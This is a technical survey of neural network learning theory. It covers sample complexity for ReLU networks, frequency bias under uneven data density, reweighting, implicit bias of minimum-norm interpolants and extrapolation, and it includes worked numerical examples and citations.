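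Much of the shortfall can come from optimisation, as the jump shows. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate the jump as closely as desired in L² distance, but an error of 0.01 requires a weight of about 10,000. Adcock and Dexter started the weights near zero to keep training from failing, and the weights never grew large enough for high accuracy, a problem that more samples alone would not have solved.

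### Narrowing the gap with assumptions

Extra assumptions about the target can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Lᵖ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, Voigtlaender (2022) studied Barron functions, which are sums of waves whose total strength stays finite even when higher frequencies are weighted more heavily. A smoothness parameter σ sets how much more heavily. For σ = 1, networks with one hidden layer of n units can approximate these functions with a root mean squared error of order n^(−½), whatever the number of input variables.

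Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible root mean squared error from m samples falls as m^−(½ + σ/d), so achieving a small average error stays feasible in high dimensions. In uniform distance, the error falls only as m^(−σ/d), which is slow unless σ is comparable to d. The constants in front of these rates may grow quickly with d.

Even stronger assumptions allow faster learning. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions*, consider functions that extend smoothly to complex inputs and depend less and less on later variables. They prove that a suitable network and training procedure come close to the best rate any method could achieve. For one level of smoothness, the average error with m samples falls almost as fast as m^(−3/2). But they choose the hidden layers by hand to reproduce certain polynomials and train only the last layer, so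 the method amounts to polynomial fitting. For networks trained in every layer, they expect current proof techniques to give a rate of m^(−1/2) at best.

Adcock and colleagues also show that the gap occurs outside neural networks. If the functions in a class have infinitely many variables and nobody knows which ones matter most, no method can learn the class uniformly from finite data, even though polynomials with few terms approximate every function in it well. Berner and colleagues call their own results "highly specific to classes of neural networks". This is a fair contrast with ordinary polynomials, but having to choose which terms to use can create a gap for polynomials too.

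Smoother activation functions have produced mixed results. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (Abdeljawad and Grohs, 2023) replaces the ReLU with its square, which has no kink. The best rate in uniform distance is still at most 8/d, however well such networks approximate the target.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, found an advantage for smooth activations under stronger assumptions. They first proved that ReLU networks fitted by least squares to noisy data can have the best possible rate in L²(P) distance while their worst-case uniform error falls no faster than m^(−1/(d+1)). This happens even with a smooth target, uniformly distributed inputs and a limit on the network's slopes. They explain it with a classical inequality for a function u on the unit cube, here the difference between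 the network and the target:

largest value of |u| ≤ C · S^(d/(2s+d)) · ε^(2s/(2s+d)).

Here ε is the root mean squared value of u, S bounds the size of u and its derivatives up to order s, and C is a constant. A ReLU network has kinks, so the inequality applies only with s up to 1. With s = 1 and 15 inputs, and ignoring constants, a root mean squared error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the largest error is at most about 0.34. If s could be 30, the bound would be about 0.0006.

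Ding and colleagues prove faster uniform rates for networks with smooth activations when the target is a composition of smooth functions that each depend on few variables. This is consistent with the result for squared ReLUs because Abdeljawad and Grohs assume only that networks approximate the target well, which allows hidden bumps. The structure that Ding and colleagues assume limits the height of such bumps.

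### When the test inputs change

A missed bump adds little to the average error while test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. But if many new inputs fall in the bump's cell, the average error can become large, just as the narrow spike's L²(P) distance from zero rose from 0.01 to 0.58 when P moved onto it. With uniform training data, the cell lies inside the support of the training distribution, so checking that the new inputs fall within that support would not reveal the problem.

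Berner and colleagues list distribution shift among the applications that need uniform accuracy. For two continuous functions on the cube, the uniform distance equals the largest L²(Q) distance over all test distributions Q, because Q can put all its probability on the input where the functions differ most. An error guarantee that holds for every test distribution on the cube is therefore a guarantee in uniform distance, and for these network classes that requires exponentially many samples. A guarantee for one specific test distribution can require far fewer, if that distribution does not concentrate where training data are sparse. A single sample from the middle of the cell would reveal the bump, but nothing in the training data indicates which cell to check.

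## How data density affects what is learned and how fast

The functional derivative of the loss at an input is proportional to the density of training data there. An error at a common input therefore changes the weights more than an equal error at a rare one, so networks learn faster where data are dense. Whether density also affects the final function depends on how long training lasts and whether the network can fit every sample.

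### How the error changes during training

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each weight θ changes at the rate −∂L/∂θ. Let e = f − g be the error function, and let L be half its mean square under P. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all weights, of ∂f(x)/∂θ times the rate of change of θ. Substituting the gradient of L gives

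de(x)/dt = −∫ K(x, x′) e(x′) dP(x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

The function K is called a kernel. It measures how strongly a correction at x′ moves the output at x. The right-hand side is linear in e, so the equation can be shortened to

de/dt = −Me,

where M is the learning operator. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this equation is exact for squared error and a network of any size, although M usually changes as the weights change.

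A straight line f(x) = a + bx, trained only on inputs at −1 and 1, illustrates the equation. Its kernel is K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′, which equals 2 when x and x′ are the same training input and 0 when they are different ones. The error at each input therefore shrinks independently, at a rate of twice that input's share of the data. If 90 percent of the samples are at −1, the rates are 1.8 at −1 and 0.2 at 1.

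There are no data at x = 3, but K(3, 1) = 4 and K(3, −1) = −2, so corrections at the two training inputs also move the prediction there. Suppose the target is 1 at both training inputs, the line starts at zero, and 90 percent of the samples are at −1. The prediction at 3 first falls, reaching −0.47 at time 1, and then climbs to 1. If 90 percent of the samples are at 1 instead, the prediction rises to a peak of about 1.62 near time 1.8 and then falls back to 1. The density of the samples changes the path of the prediction but not its final value, and the target's value at 3 affects neither.

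*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a formula that Domingos published in 2020. The formula expresses a network's final prediction at any input as its initial prediction plus a sum over the training samples. Each sample contributes its error multiplied by K, accumulated over the whole of training. K compares the effects of the weights at two inputs, not the inputs themselves, so it can be large even when the inputs are far apart. The formula holds even if K changes during training.

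An eigenfunction of M is a pattern φ that M only rescales, so Mφ = λφ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. While M stays constant, an error with this pattern keeps its shape and shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). Any other error is a sum of eigenfunctions, each shrinking at its own rate, plus a part that M sends to zero and training never removes. A network with d weights has at most d patterns with nonzero eigenvalues.

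In very wide networks the weights barely move during training, and Jacot and colleagues proved that K approaches a fixed limit, the neural tangent kernel. The eigenfunctions of M then describe all of training. Finding them requires knowing the density p, which is part of M. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody has a formula for the density of real data, and that exact solutions exist mainly for simple cases such as uniform data on a sphere.

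### Waves on a circle

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, solved a case with uneven data. Their network is very wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training changes only that layer. The inputs lie on a circle, so a single angle x describes each of them, and the density is constant within each of several regions. The kernel is

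K(x, z) = (1 + cos(x − z)) · (π − |x − z|) / 4π,

which is 1/2 when the angles are equal, 1/8 when they are a quarter turn apart and 0 when they are opposite.

An eigenfunction f satisfies ∫ K(x, z) p(z) f(z) dz = λf(x). The kernel has a kink where z = x, and differentiating twice turns this kink into a term that depends only on the density and the function at x itself, −p(x)f(x)/π. Basri and colleagues differentiate four more times to eliminate the remaining integrals and arrive at

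f″(x) = −p(x) f(x) / (πλ).

A wave sin(κx) satisfies f″ = −κ²f, so in a region with density p, the eigenfunction is a wave with frequency κ = √(p/(πλ)). The eigenvalue λ is the same all around the circle, so the frequency of a single eigenfunction varies from region to region in proportion to √p. If the densities are in the ratio 1:2:4, the frequencies are in the ratio 1:1.41:2.

Solving for λ gives p/(πκ²), so the time needed to learn a wave of frequency κ is proportional to κ²/p. (For uniform data, this eigenvalue is exact for odd frequencies and close for even ones, except the lowest.) Basri and colleagues prove that learning a wave around the entire circle takes time of order κ²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle, because the network takes longest to learn the wave where data is sparsest.

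For their three densities, the relative times are:

| Relative density | Frequency 5 | Frequency 10 | Frequency 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Halving the density doubles the time in each column. The times along each row show frequency bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow variation before fast variation. When Basri and colleagues trained a network to fit sine waves using data with these densities, the time grew with the square of the frequency in every region. The median ratios of the times between regions were 1:1.96:3.89, close to the predicted 1:2:4.

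The evidence is weaker in higher dimensions. For inputs with d coordinates on a sphere, Basri and colleagues conjecture that learning takes time of order κᵈ/p*. They tested this on an ordinary sphere, where d = 3, by making one half 2, 3 or 4 times as dense as the other. Networks learned the dense half faster by factors of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attribute the shortfall to the experiment's sensitivity to which points were sampled. The computed eigenfunctions for ten-layer networks on the circle looked the same as those for two-layer networks, but deep networks had a milder bias at low frequencies and learned frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

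The bias towards low frequencies may follow from a more fundamental one. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie and Lai, 2026) studied networks that solve a differential equation and concluded that the bias depends on the eigenfunctions of the kernel that governs training. When these eigenfunctions are waves, the remaining error is concentrated at high frequencies. In ordinary dense networks, each eigenfunction mixed many frequencies, and the remaining error was equally large at all of them. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) similarly describes a bias towards the main patterns of variation in the dataset, with low frequencies as a special case.

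### Early stopping with uneven data

Practitioners often stop training early to avoid fitting noise in the labels. One reason this can work is frequency bias, which leads networks to learn a slowly varying signal before rapidly varying noise. Basri and colleagues point out that uneven data density can disrupt this order.

Suppose the signal has frequency 5 and the noise is a ripple of frequency 10. According to the table, the network takes 4 units of time to learn the signal in the sparsest region, and the same time to fit the ripple in the densest region. There is therefore no time to stop training when the network has learned the signal everywhere without fitting the ripple anywhere. In general, the network fits the ripple in the dense region before it learns the signal in the sparse region if the ratio of the ripple's frequency to the signal's is below the square root of the ratio of the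 dense region's density to the sparse region's. In an example plotted by Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow component well in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast component in the dense region.

The problem is less serious when each label has its own independent noise. After a given training time, the network has fitted waves up to a frequency proportional to √p. In a region with four times the density, the shortest waves it has fitted are therefore half as long but contain twice as many samples each, so the noise averages out better than in the sparse region. Fitting finer detail where data are plentiful can even be desirable, and Basri and colleagues mention penalties designed in earlier work to encourage it. Their warning applies most strongly to noise that neighbouring samples share, like the ripple.

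Large image networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars. In larger, deeper networks it hardly fell, and the best accuracy came after the network had fitted all the random labels. The same happened when the randomly labelled pictures were of cats and dogs.

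They also prove that a fixed kernel can behave this way. In their model, the part of the kernel that learns the shared rule trades off against the part that memorises individual labels, and at one balance between them, training to an exact fit is better than stopping earlier. How deep networks come to behave similarly is an open question. The networks they tested differ from those of Basri and colleagues in both architecture and data, so the circle results still hold for the kernel they describe but are a poor guide to when to stop training an image classifier.

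### Reweighting by quadrature

Weighting the samples can correct uneven learning speeds. The usual training loss approximates an integral over P. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, instead approximate an integral over the circle or sphere with a quadrature rule, which is a weighted sum over the samples. Each sample xᵢ gets a weight of about 1/(n · p(xᵢ)). These weights cancel the density, so M becomes nearly the operator for uniform data, whose eigenfunctions on the circle are ordinary sines and cosines.

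In the early-stopping example, these weights would make the ripple take four times as long as the signal in every region, so one stopping time would work everywhere. But each sample in a sparse region would count for more, so its noise would also have more influence.

Yu and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of nine sine waves, with frequencies 1 to 9, using 1,140 unevenly spaced points on the circle. The network's tendency to learn low frequencies first was clearer when the loss used quadrature weights to account for the uneven spacing. The time to learn each wave grew roughly as the square of its frequency. They note that ordinary training on uneven data does not guarantee that low frequencies are learned first.

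They also changed the loss so that errors at frequency ℓ count (1 + ℓ)²ˢ times as much, where s is adjustable. Positive values of s speed up the learning of high frequencies, and for s above 2 the network learned the nine waves in reverse order. Negative values strengthen the usual bias toward low frequencies, which helped a network remove fine-grained noise from pictures of digits.

Both methods need enough samples to approximate the integral. Like other importance weights, quadrature weights cannot fill a gap in the data and can be very large for isolated samples. The convergence proof by Yu and colleagues limits the step size in inverse proportion to the largest weight, so a few isolated samples may slow training everywhere.

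### When the weights make no difference

If a model with a fixed kernel fits every sample exactly, the weights on the samples affect only how it gets there. Let sample i have the weight wᵢ, let f₀ be the initial function, and let **K** be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. During training, each sample changes the prediction at x by its current error times wᵢ · K(x, xᵢ), with the sign reversed. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

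f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where aᵢ is the total correction from sample i. An exact fit requires **K**a = y − f₀, with f₀ evaluated at the training inputs. If **K** is invertible, this equation has only one solution, which does not involve the weights. The straight line reached the same value at x = 3 under both distributions for this reason.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear models with more coefficients than samples, even when the weights change during training. ERM is ordinary training without weights. The paper extends the result to wide networks trained with squared error, where the difference between weighted and unweighted training shrinks to zero as the width grows. In a demonstration with five pictures of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, three weighting schemes produced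 the same linear model.

The result is about weighting a fixed set of samples. Collecting more data from a region is different because it adds new inputs at which the function must match the target. Weighting and density can also affect the final function in several other cases.

Data density affects the learned function when training time is limited, because the density weights still matter until the fit is exact. It also does so when capacity is limited, as in the straight-line fits to x². For a line, only two patterns of M have nonzero eigenvalues, and the remaining error is uncorrelated with both under P. Changing P changes which line meets this condition.

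When labels are noisy, two samples can have the same input but different labels. No function fits both, and their weighted average minimizes the squared error. If all the inputs are distinct, a flexible model can fit every label, so the sample weights don't affect the final function. That function also fits the noise, so it is usually better to stop training earlier or add a penalty, which makes density matter again.

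A penalty on the distance from the initial weights makes this precise. If the penalty has strength μ, the equation for a becomes

(**K** + μ**W**⁻¹)a = y − f₀,

where **W** is the diagonal matrix of sample weights. Sample i behaves as if it had its own penalty of μ/wᵢ, so the model fits samples with low weights less closely. Zhai and colleagues prove that the effect is small unless the penalty is strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably. In their demonstration, the weighting schemes still agreed at a penalty of 0.1 but not at 10.

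### Importance weighting in deep networks

These results may explain why Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of importance weights on image classifiers faded with long training. The match is not exact, because their classifiers were trained with cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so the network's weights keep growing instead of settling.

Earlier theory showed that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent slowly approaches the straight boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The position of this boundary depends on where those examples lie, not on their importance weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a similar formal account for deep models. Zhai and colleagues explain that their proof for wide networks does not cover unpenalised cross-entropy, because the network's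 parameters grow until its fixed-kernel approximation no longer holds.

Byrd and Lipton's other tests are consistent with this explanation. L2 regularisation, which limits the growth of the network's weights, restored some of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not penalise large weights, did not restore it. When they flipped 5 percent of the training labels, importance weighting still had little effect after long training, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

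But the effect of the weights takes a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a transformer for text, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually train BERT on such a task for 3 or 4 passes through the data, but the most strongly weighted models needed more than 100 passes to settle. The effect began to fade long after the networks had classified every training example correctly. So weights can matter a good deal at ordinary training lengths. They may matter more for small models, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that loss weighting affects larger models less.

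Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the others. Without loss re-weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When the loss for each digit was weighted in inverse proportion to its frequency, the network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

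To explain this, they analyse a simplified network in which each example's internal representation can change freely. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times faster. For R = 10, the predicted ratio is 3.2, while the ratio measured in the experiment was 183/40 ≈ 4.6. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes the learning speeds roughly equal. The weights don't change the end result, because the simplified network can fit every label.

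Learning rare classes faster does not necessarily help in practice. Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real distribution shifts in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training, even with early stopping.

### When the network learns features

In practical networks, K changes during training as the hidden layers come to respond to features useful for the task, and this changes M and its eigenfunctions. The equation de/dt = −Me still holds at each moment, but predicting the whole of training also requires an equation for M. The change in M depends on second derivatives of the network with respect to its weights, the change in those depends on third derivatives, and so on. Zhang and colleagues call this the closure problem.

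Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, worked out a single large gradient step exactly enough to see the change. Their target varies along only one direction w\* in a space with many dimensions, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. They study the part of K that comes from the output weights. After the step, it is approximately the old kernel applied to transformed inputs:

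k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x′), where Γ = A · I + B · w\*w\*ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and A and B are numbers that depend on the step size, the amount of data and other factors. The transformation stretches the inputs along w\*, the direction that matters for the target. It enlarges the eigenvalues of patterns aligned with the target and mixes some of the leading eigenfunctions. Learning speed then depends on the target as well as on density and frequency. This can help a lot, because networks can learn such targets from a number of samples proportional to the number of dimensions, which is too few for fixed kernels to reach arbitrary precision.

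Density also influences which features the network learns. Dou and Liang (2019), in *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels*, prove that when gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network reaches a stationary point, the network is the best L²(P) approximation to the target within a function space determined by the final weights. This space depends on both the data distribution P and the target, so changing the density can change the space as well as the best approximation within it.

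Some preference for smooth functions may remain while K changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that random noise in training favours an M whose largest eigenvalues belong to the functions that the most weight settings can produce. In ReLU networks these are smooth functions, because less smooth ones require a more complicated arrangement of bends. The effect grows with the noise and disappears without it. Their derivation assumes equally strong noise in every direction of function space. Random label noise can approximate this, but ordinary minibatch sampling does not.

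The fixed-kernel account predicted training times well for wide networks learning sine waves on a circle. It is less reliable for networks of ordinary size, which Guo and colleagues say outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by substantial margins. The proofs also require extremely wide networks. In the theorem by Basri and colleagues for deep networks, the width must grow at least as fast as the 24th power of the number of samples, which for 100 samples is 10⁴⁸ before any other factors. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments used far smaller networks.

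Even if K changes during training, the density p multiplies the error inside M at every moment, so an input with no data never contributes to training. But the proof that sample weights don't affect the final function requires a fixed K, because it adds up corrections made with the same K throughout. If K changes, the weights can influence how it changes, and training with two different weightings may produce different functions even when both fit the data exactly. The agreement between Byrd and Lipton's differently weighted classifiers suggests that the difference is often small for image labels, but no theorem guarantees this for networks of ordinary width.

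## What networks do between data points and beyond them

When a network fits every sample exactly, implicit bias determines its values at all other inputs. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, mathematicians can describe this bias almost completely and compute which curves it favours. Larger networks are harder to analyse, and much of what is known about them comes from experiments.

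### Implicit bias as a second functional

The loss L gives the same number to every function that passes through all the training points. A second functional R can break the tie by giving lower numbers to the functions that a learning method prefers. Training then amounts to minimising

L(f) + λR(f), with λ > 0.

As λ shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches a function with the lowest R among those with the lowest L. In *Inductive Bias of Neural Networks and Selected Applications*, Heiss (2024) tries to find such a functional R for as many learning methods as possible, and notes that some methods have none.

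Weight decay penalizes weights, so it needs to be translated into a penalty on functions. Many weight settings give the same function, and the natural choice is to assign each function the smallest weight penalty among the settings that produce it.

### The cost of a bend

Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. The unit a · ReLU(wx + b) has one bend, where its slope changes by |aw|. Suppose that the penalty on this unit is ½(a² + w²), with no charge for the bias b. Doubling a and halving w leaves the function unchanged, so training can balance the two weights. The penalty is lowest when they have the same size, and it then equals |aw|, the change in slope. Small weights therefore mean little total bending, which for the whole function is

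∫ |f″(x)| dx.

At a sharp bend, f″ is an infinitely narrow spike whose area is the change in slope.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that the exact cost of a function is

R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. The second term accounts for straight lines. The function f(x) = x has no bends, but a ReLU network needs two units to produce it, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and they cost 2.

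For example, the slopes between neighbouring training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) are 0, 1 and 2, so any curve through all four must change slope by at least 2 in total. Joining the points with straight lines achieves this minimum and gives the function ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). The function 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5) also passes through all four points and achieves the minimum, with a single change in slope of 2 at x = 1.5. At that point, the first function equals 0.5 and the second equals 0.

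Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always achieves the smallest weight norm possible for fitting them, but that other functions may achieve the same norm. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a very weak weight penalty. Both networks fitted the points with the smallest possible norm, 4.35, but computed different functions.

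Hanin's *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) describes all the functions that tie for the lowest cost when the network also has a free linear term, which removes the second part of the cost. They depend on the sign of the curvature at each data point, which is positive if the slope of the joined-up line increases there and negative if it decreases. Between neighbouring points with opposite signs, or where one of them has no curvature, the network must follow the straight line. If both signs are positive, it can follow any convex path that stays below the straight line and above the extensions of the lines on either side. If both are negative, it can follow any concave path that stays above the straight line and below those extensions.

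In the example, the curvature is positive at x = 1 and x = 2. Between these points, the network must lie on or below x − 1 and on or above both 0 and 2x − 3. At x = 1.5, it can therefore take any value from 0 to 0.5. To the left of 1 and to the right of 2, it can only join the data points with straight lines.

Hanin's rule also implies that the network is never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. This limit on slope is needed to guarantee the network's accuracy between data points. If the target's slope never exceeds S and the data are m noiseless samples at 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, the network's error on [0, 1] is at most 2S/m. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

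Charging for the biases as well breaks the tie. A unit that bends at x = c has b = −wc, so w² + b² = w²(1 + c²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the cost becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) · |f″(x)| dx,

again with a free linear term. They prove that only one function now has the lowest cost, and that under certain conditions on the data it has the fewest bends possible. For the four points, it is 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5), which costs 3.61, against 3.65 for joining the dots. The prediction at 1.5 thus becomes exactly 0, although the difference in cost is only about 1 percent. Boursier and Flammarion think that this version is closer to what training does, because gradient descent updates biases and weights in the same way.

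### Smooth curves from wide networks

Very wide networks can behave differently, because their weights barely move during training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) shows that, under a common scaling of the weights, training the whole network gives almost the same function as training only the output weights. The bends stay at their random initial positions, and training changes only how much the slope changes at each one. Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared changes to the output weights.

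Squaring favours gradual curves. If 100 neighbouring units share a slope change of 2 equally, the absolute changes still add up to 2, but the squared changes add up to 0.04 instead of 4. In the limit of infinite width, the trained function minimises

∫ (f″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

among functions that fit the data, where f₀ is the function before training. The function ζ(x) is large where many units bend near x or have large input weights, so the network can curve cheaply there. A network with n units differs from this ideal solution by an amount of order 1/√n over the range of the data. (The theorem requires subtracting a suitable straight line from the data first, but Jin and Montúfar argue that the result holds approximately without this step.)

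If f₀ is zero and ζ is constant, the solution is the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces with no curvature at either end. For the four points, its second derivative rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 1, stays there until x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 3. Its value at 1.5 is 0.35. Its total bending is 2.4, more than the minimum of 2, so a penalty on the weights would not select this curve.

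The initial weights and biases determine ζ. If they come from uniform distributions of the same width, as in the default settings of the software library PyTorch, ζ is constant only between −1 and 1. For ζ to stay constant up to x = 3, the range of the biases must be at least three times as wide as that of the weights. If weights and biases instead come from normal distributions with the same spread, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Curvature is then penalized 100 times as much at x = 3 as at x = 0, and the prediction at x = 1.5 falls to about 0.32.

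| Rule for choosing a function | x = 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Smallest weights, biases free | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.5 | 2 |
| Smallest weights and biases | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide network, constant ζ | −0.08 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| Wide network, normal initialisation | −0.08 | 0.32 | 1.96 |

All of these functions fit the four points exactly. The differences between them come from the penalty, the width and the initial weights.

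Jin and Montúfar also describe the function before training ends. After t steps, it is approximately a smoothing spline, which balances the squared error against the curvature penalty. The weight on the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so stopping early leaves a smoother curve that does not pass through every point.

### Several inputs, more layers and no explicit penalty

When the input has several dimensions, a ReLU unit bends along a line, plane or higher-dimensional hyperplane. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, generalise the |f″| penalty to this case. Their formula applies a kind of higher derivative to the function, integrates the result over every hyperplane, and adds up the absolute values of these integrals. Jin and Montúfar extend the wide-network result to several dimensions. For suitable initial weights,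 they obtain a sum of terms cᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖³, one for each training input xᵢ, plus a linear function. In one dimension, this is again the natural cubic spline.

Results for deep networks are less complete. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) cites a proof by Ergen and Pilanci that connecting the data points with straight lines also minimises the size of the weights in deep networks with one input. Heiss derives a functional R for certain deep ReLU networks with weight decay and many units per layer, and proves that no shallow Gaussian process has the same bias. Very wide networks otherwise tend to resemble Gaussian processes, which are fixed-kernel methods, so combining depth with weight decay produces a different kind of bias. According to *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026), it is possible to describe both the weights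 and the functions they produce exactly for networks with one input, but not yet for broader architectures.

It is also unclear how closely training without weight decay follows these penalties. Hanin considers it plausible, but not obvious, that gradient descent with a gradually vanishing weight penalty reaches one of the minimisers he describes. He cites a separate result that stochastic gradient descent with random label noise favours the same set of functions. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that even for a single ReLU neuron, no function of the weights exactly captures which solution gradient descent prefers, and that the size of the weights captures it only to within a factor of two. These penalties therefore describe some training methods exactly and others only approximately.

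Large training steps can also limit how much the learned function bends, even without a penalty term in the loss. Stochastic gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for its step size, because each step overshoots. An earlier result showed that, for a network with one input, this limits a weighted integral of |f″|, where f is the learned function. Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023) build on this result in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*. They prove that, with several inputs, there is a function that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate, but training cannot settle there unless the step size shrinks to zero. A network with two hidden layers can compute the same function at a stable minimum.

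### Where trained networks put their bends

*Exactness at Inference* measures how the bends in a small network's output change with more training data. The network had one hidden layer of 12 ReLU units, so its output could have at most 12 bends. It learned x² from evenly spaced samples on [−3, 3]. The paper counts a bend as in use if the slope changes by more than 0.05 there.

| Samples | Bends in use |
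|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 11 |
| 150 | 12 |

The error fell from 0.399 with the smallest sample to 0.052 with the largest, a factor of almost eight. Two extra bends cannot plausibly explain so large an improvement. The error of a piecewise-linear curve with well-placed bends shrinks only with the square of the number of pieces, so going from 11 pieces to 13 would reduce it by a factor of about 1.4. The extra data mostly helped the network put its bends in better places.

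Connecting five data points with straight lines takes only three bends, so most of the first network's ten bends were unnecessary for fitting the data. The data did little to determine where those bends were. The experiment covers one target and a network too small to add many bends, so it doesn't rule out that more data could increase the number of bends in larger networks.

Training also places bends less well than it could. In another test from the same paper, 24 networks of eight different widths were trained on x². Each network's largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best possible curve with the same number of straight pieces. In 23 of the 24 runs, it was also larger than the error from joining evenly spaced points on the target with the same number of pieces. A theorem about the function with the smallest weights can therefore be a poor guide to a trained network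 if the optimiser does not reach that function.

### Straight lines beyond the last data point

A ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last bend. In Hanin's minimisers, this line starts at the second-to-last data point. In the four-point example, the slope is 2 from x = 2 onwards, so the prediction at x = 10 is 17. Adding a fifth point at (4, 4) reduces the final slope to 1 and the prediction at x = 10 to 10.

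The last two points determine the entire continuation, which makes it sensitive to noise. An error of 0.1 in the last point's output changes the slope by 0.1 if the points are 1 apart, but by 10 if they are 0.01 apart. Denser data can therefore make the continuation worse if the network fits noisy outputs exactly. A stronger weight penalty reduces the problem, because the network no longer has to pass through every point.

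When a network has several inputs, its slope beyond the training data can depend on the direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error while their weights stay close to their initial values. They prove that along any ray from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant that depends on the ray's direction and the training data. At a distance t along the ray, the slope differs from that constant by at most order 1/t.

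In experiments, the networks' predictions became almost straight as soon as the inputs left the training range. A straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the predictions along each direction, for networks of various widths and depths, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is straight along every ray from the origin.

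### When a network continues a straight line correctly

Even when the target is linear, a network needs training data in enough directions to extrapolate correctly. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and both coordinates are positive in all the training data. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) then fits the data perfectly, but gives 0 at (−1, −1), where the target is −2. Ordinary linear regression would extrapolate correctly from the same data, because it cannot represent this ReLU function.

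Xu and colleagues prove that if the training support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube or sphere around the origin, the wide network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of samples grows. They also prove that for a target with d input variables, 2d examples are enough if their inputs are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues agree with the theorem. Errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions, but much larger when some coordinates were always positive or always negative, or when one coordinate never changed. The researchers suggest this may help explain why spurious correlations are harmful. For example, if every camel in the training pictures is in a desert, the data lack the combinations of features needed to separate the animal from its background.

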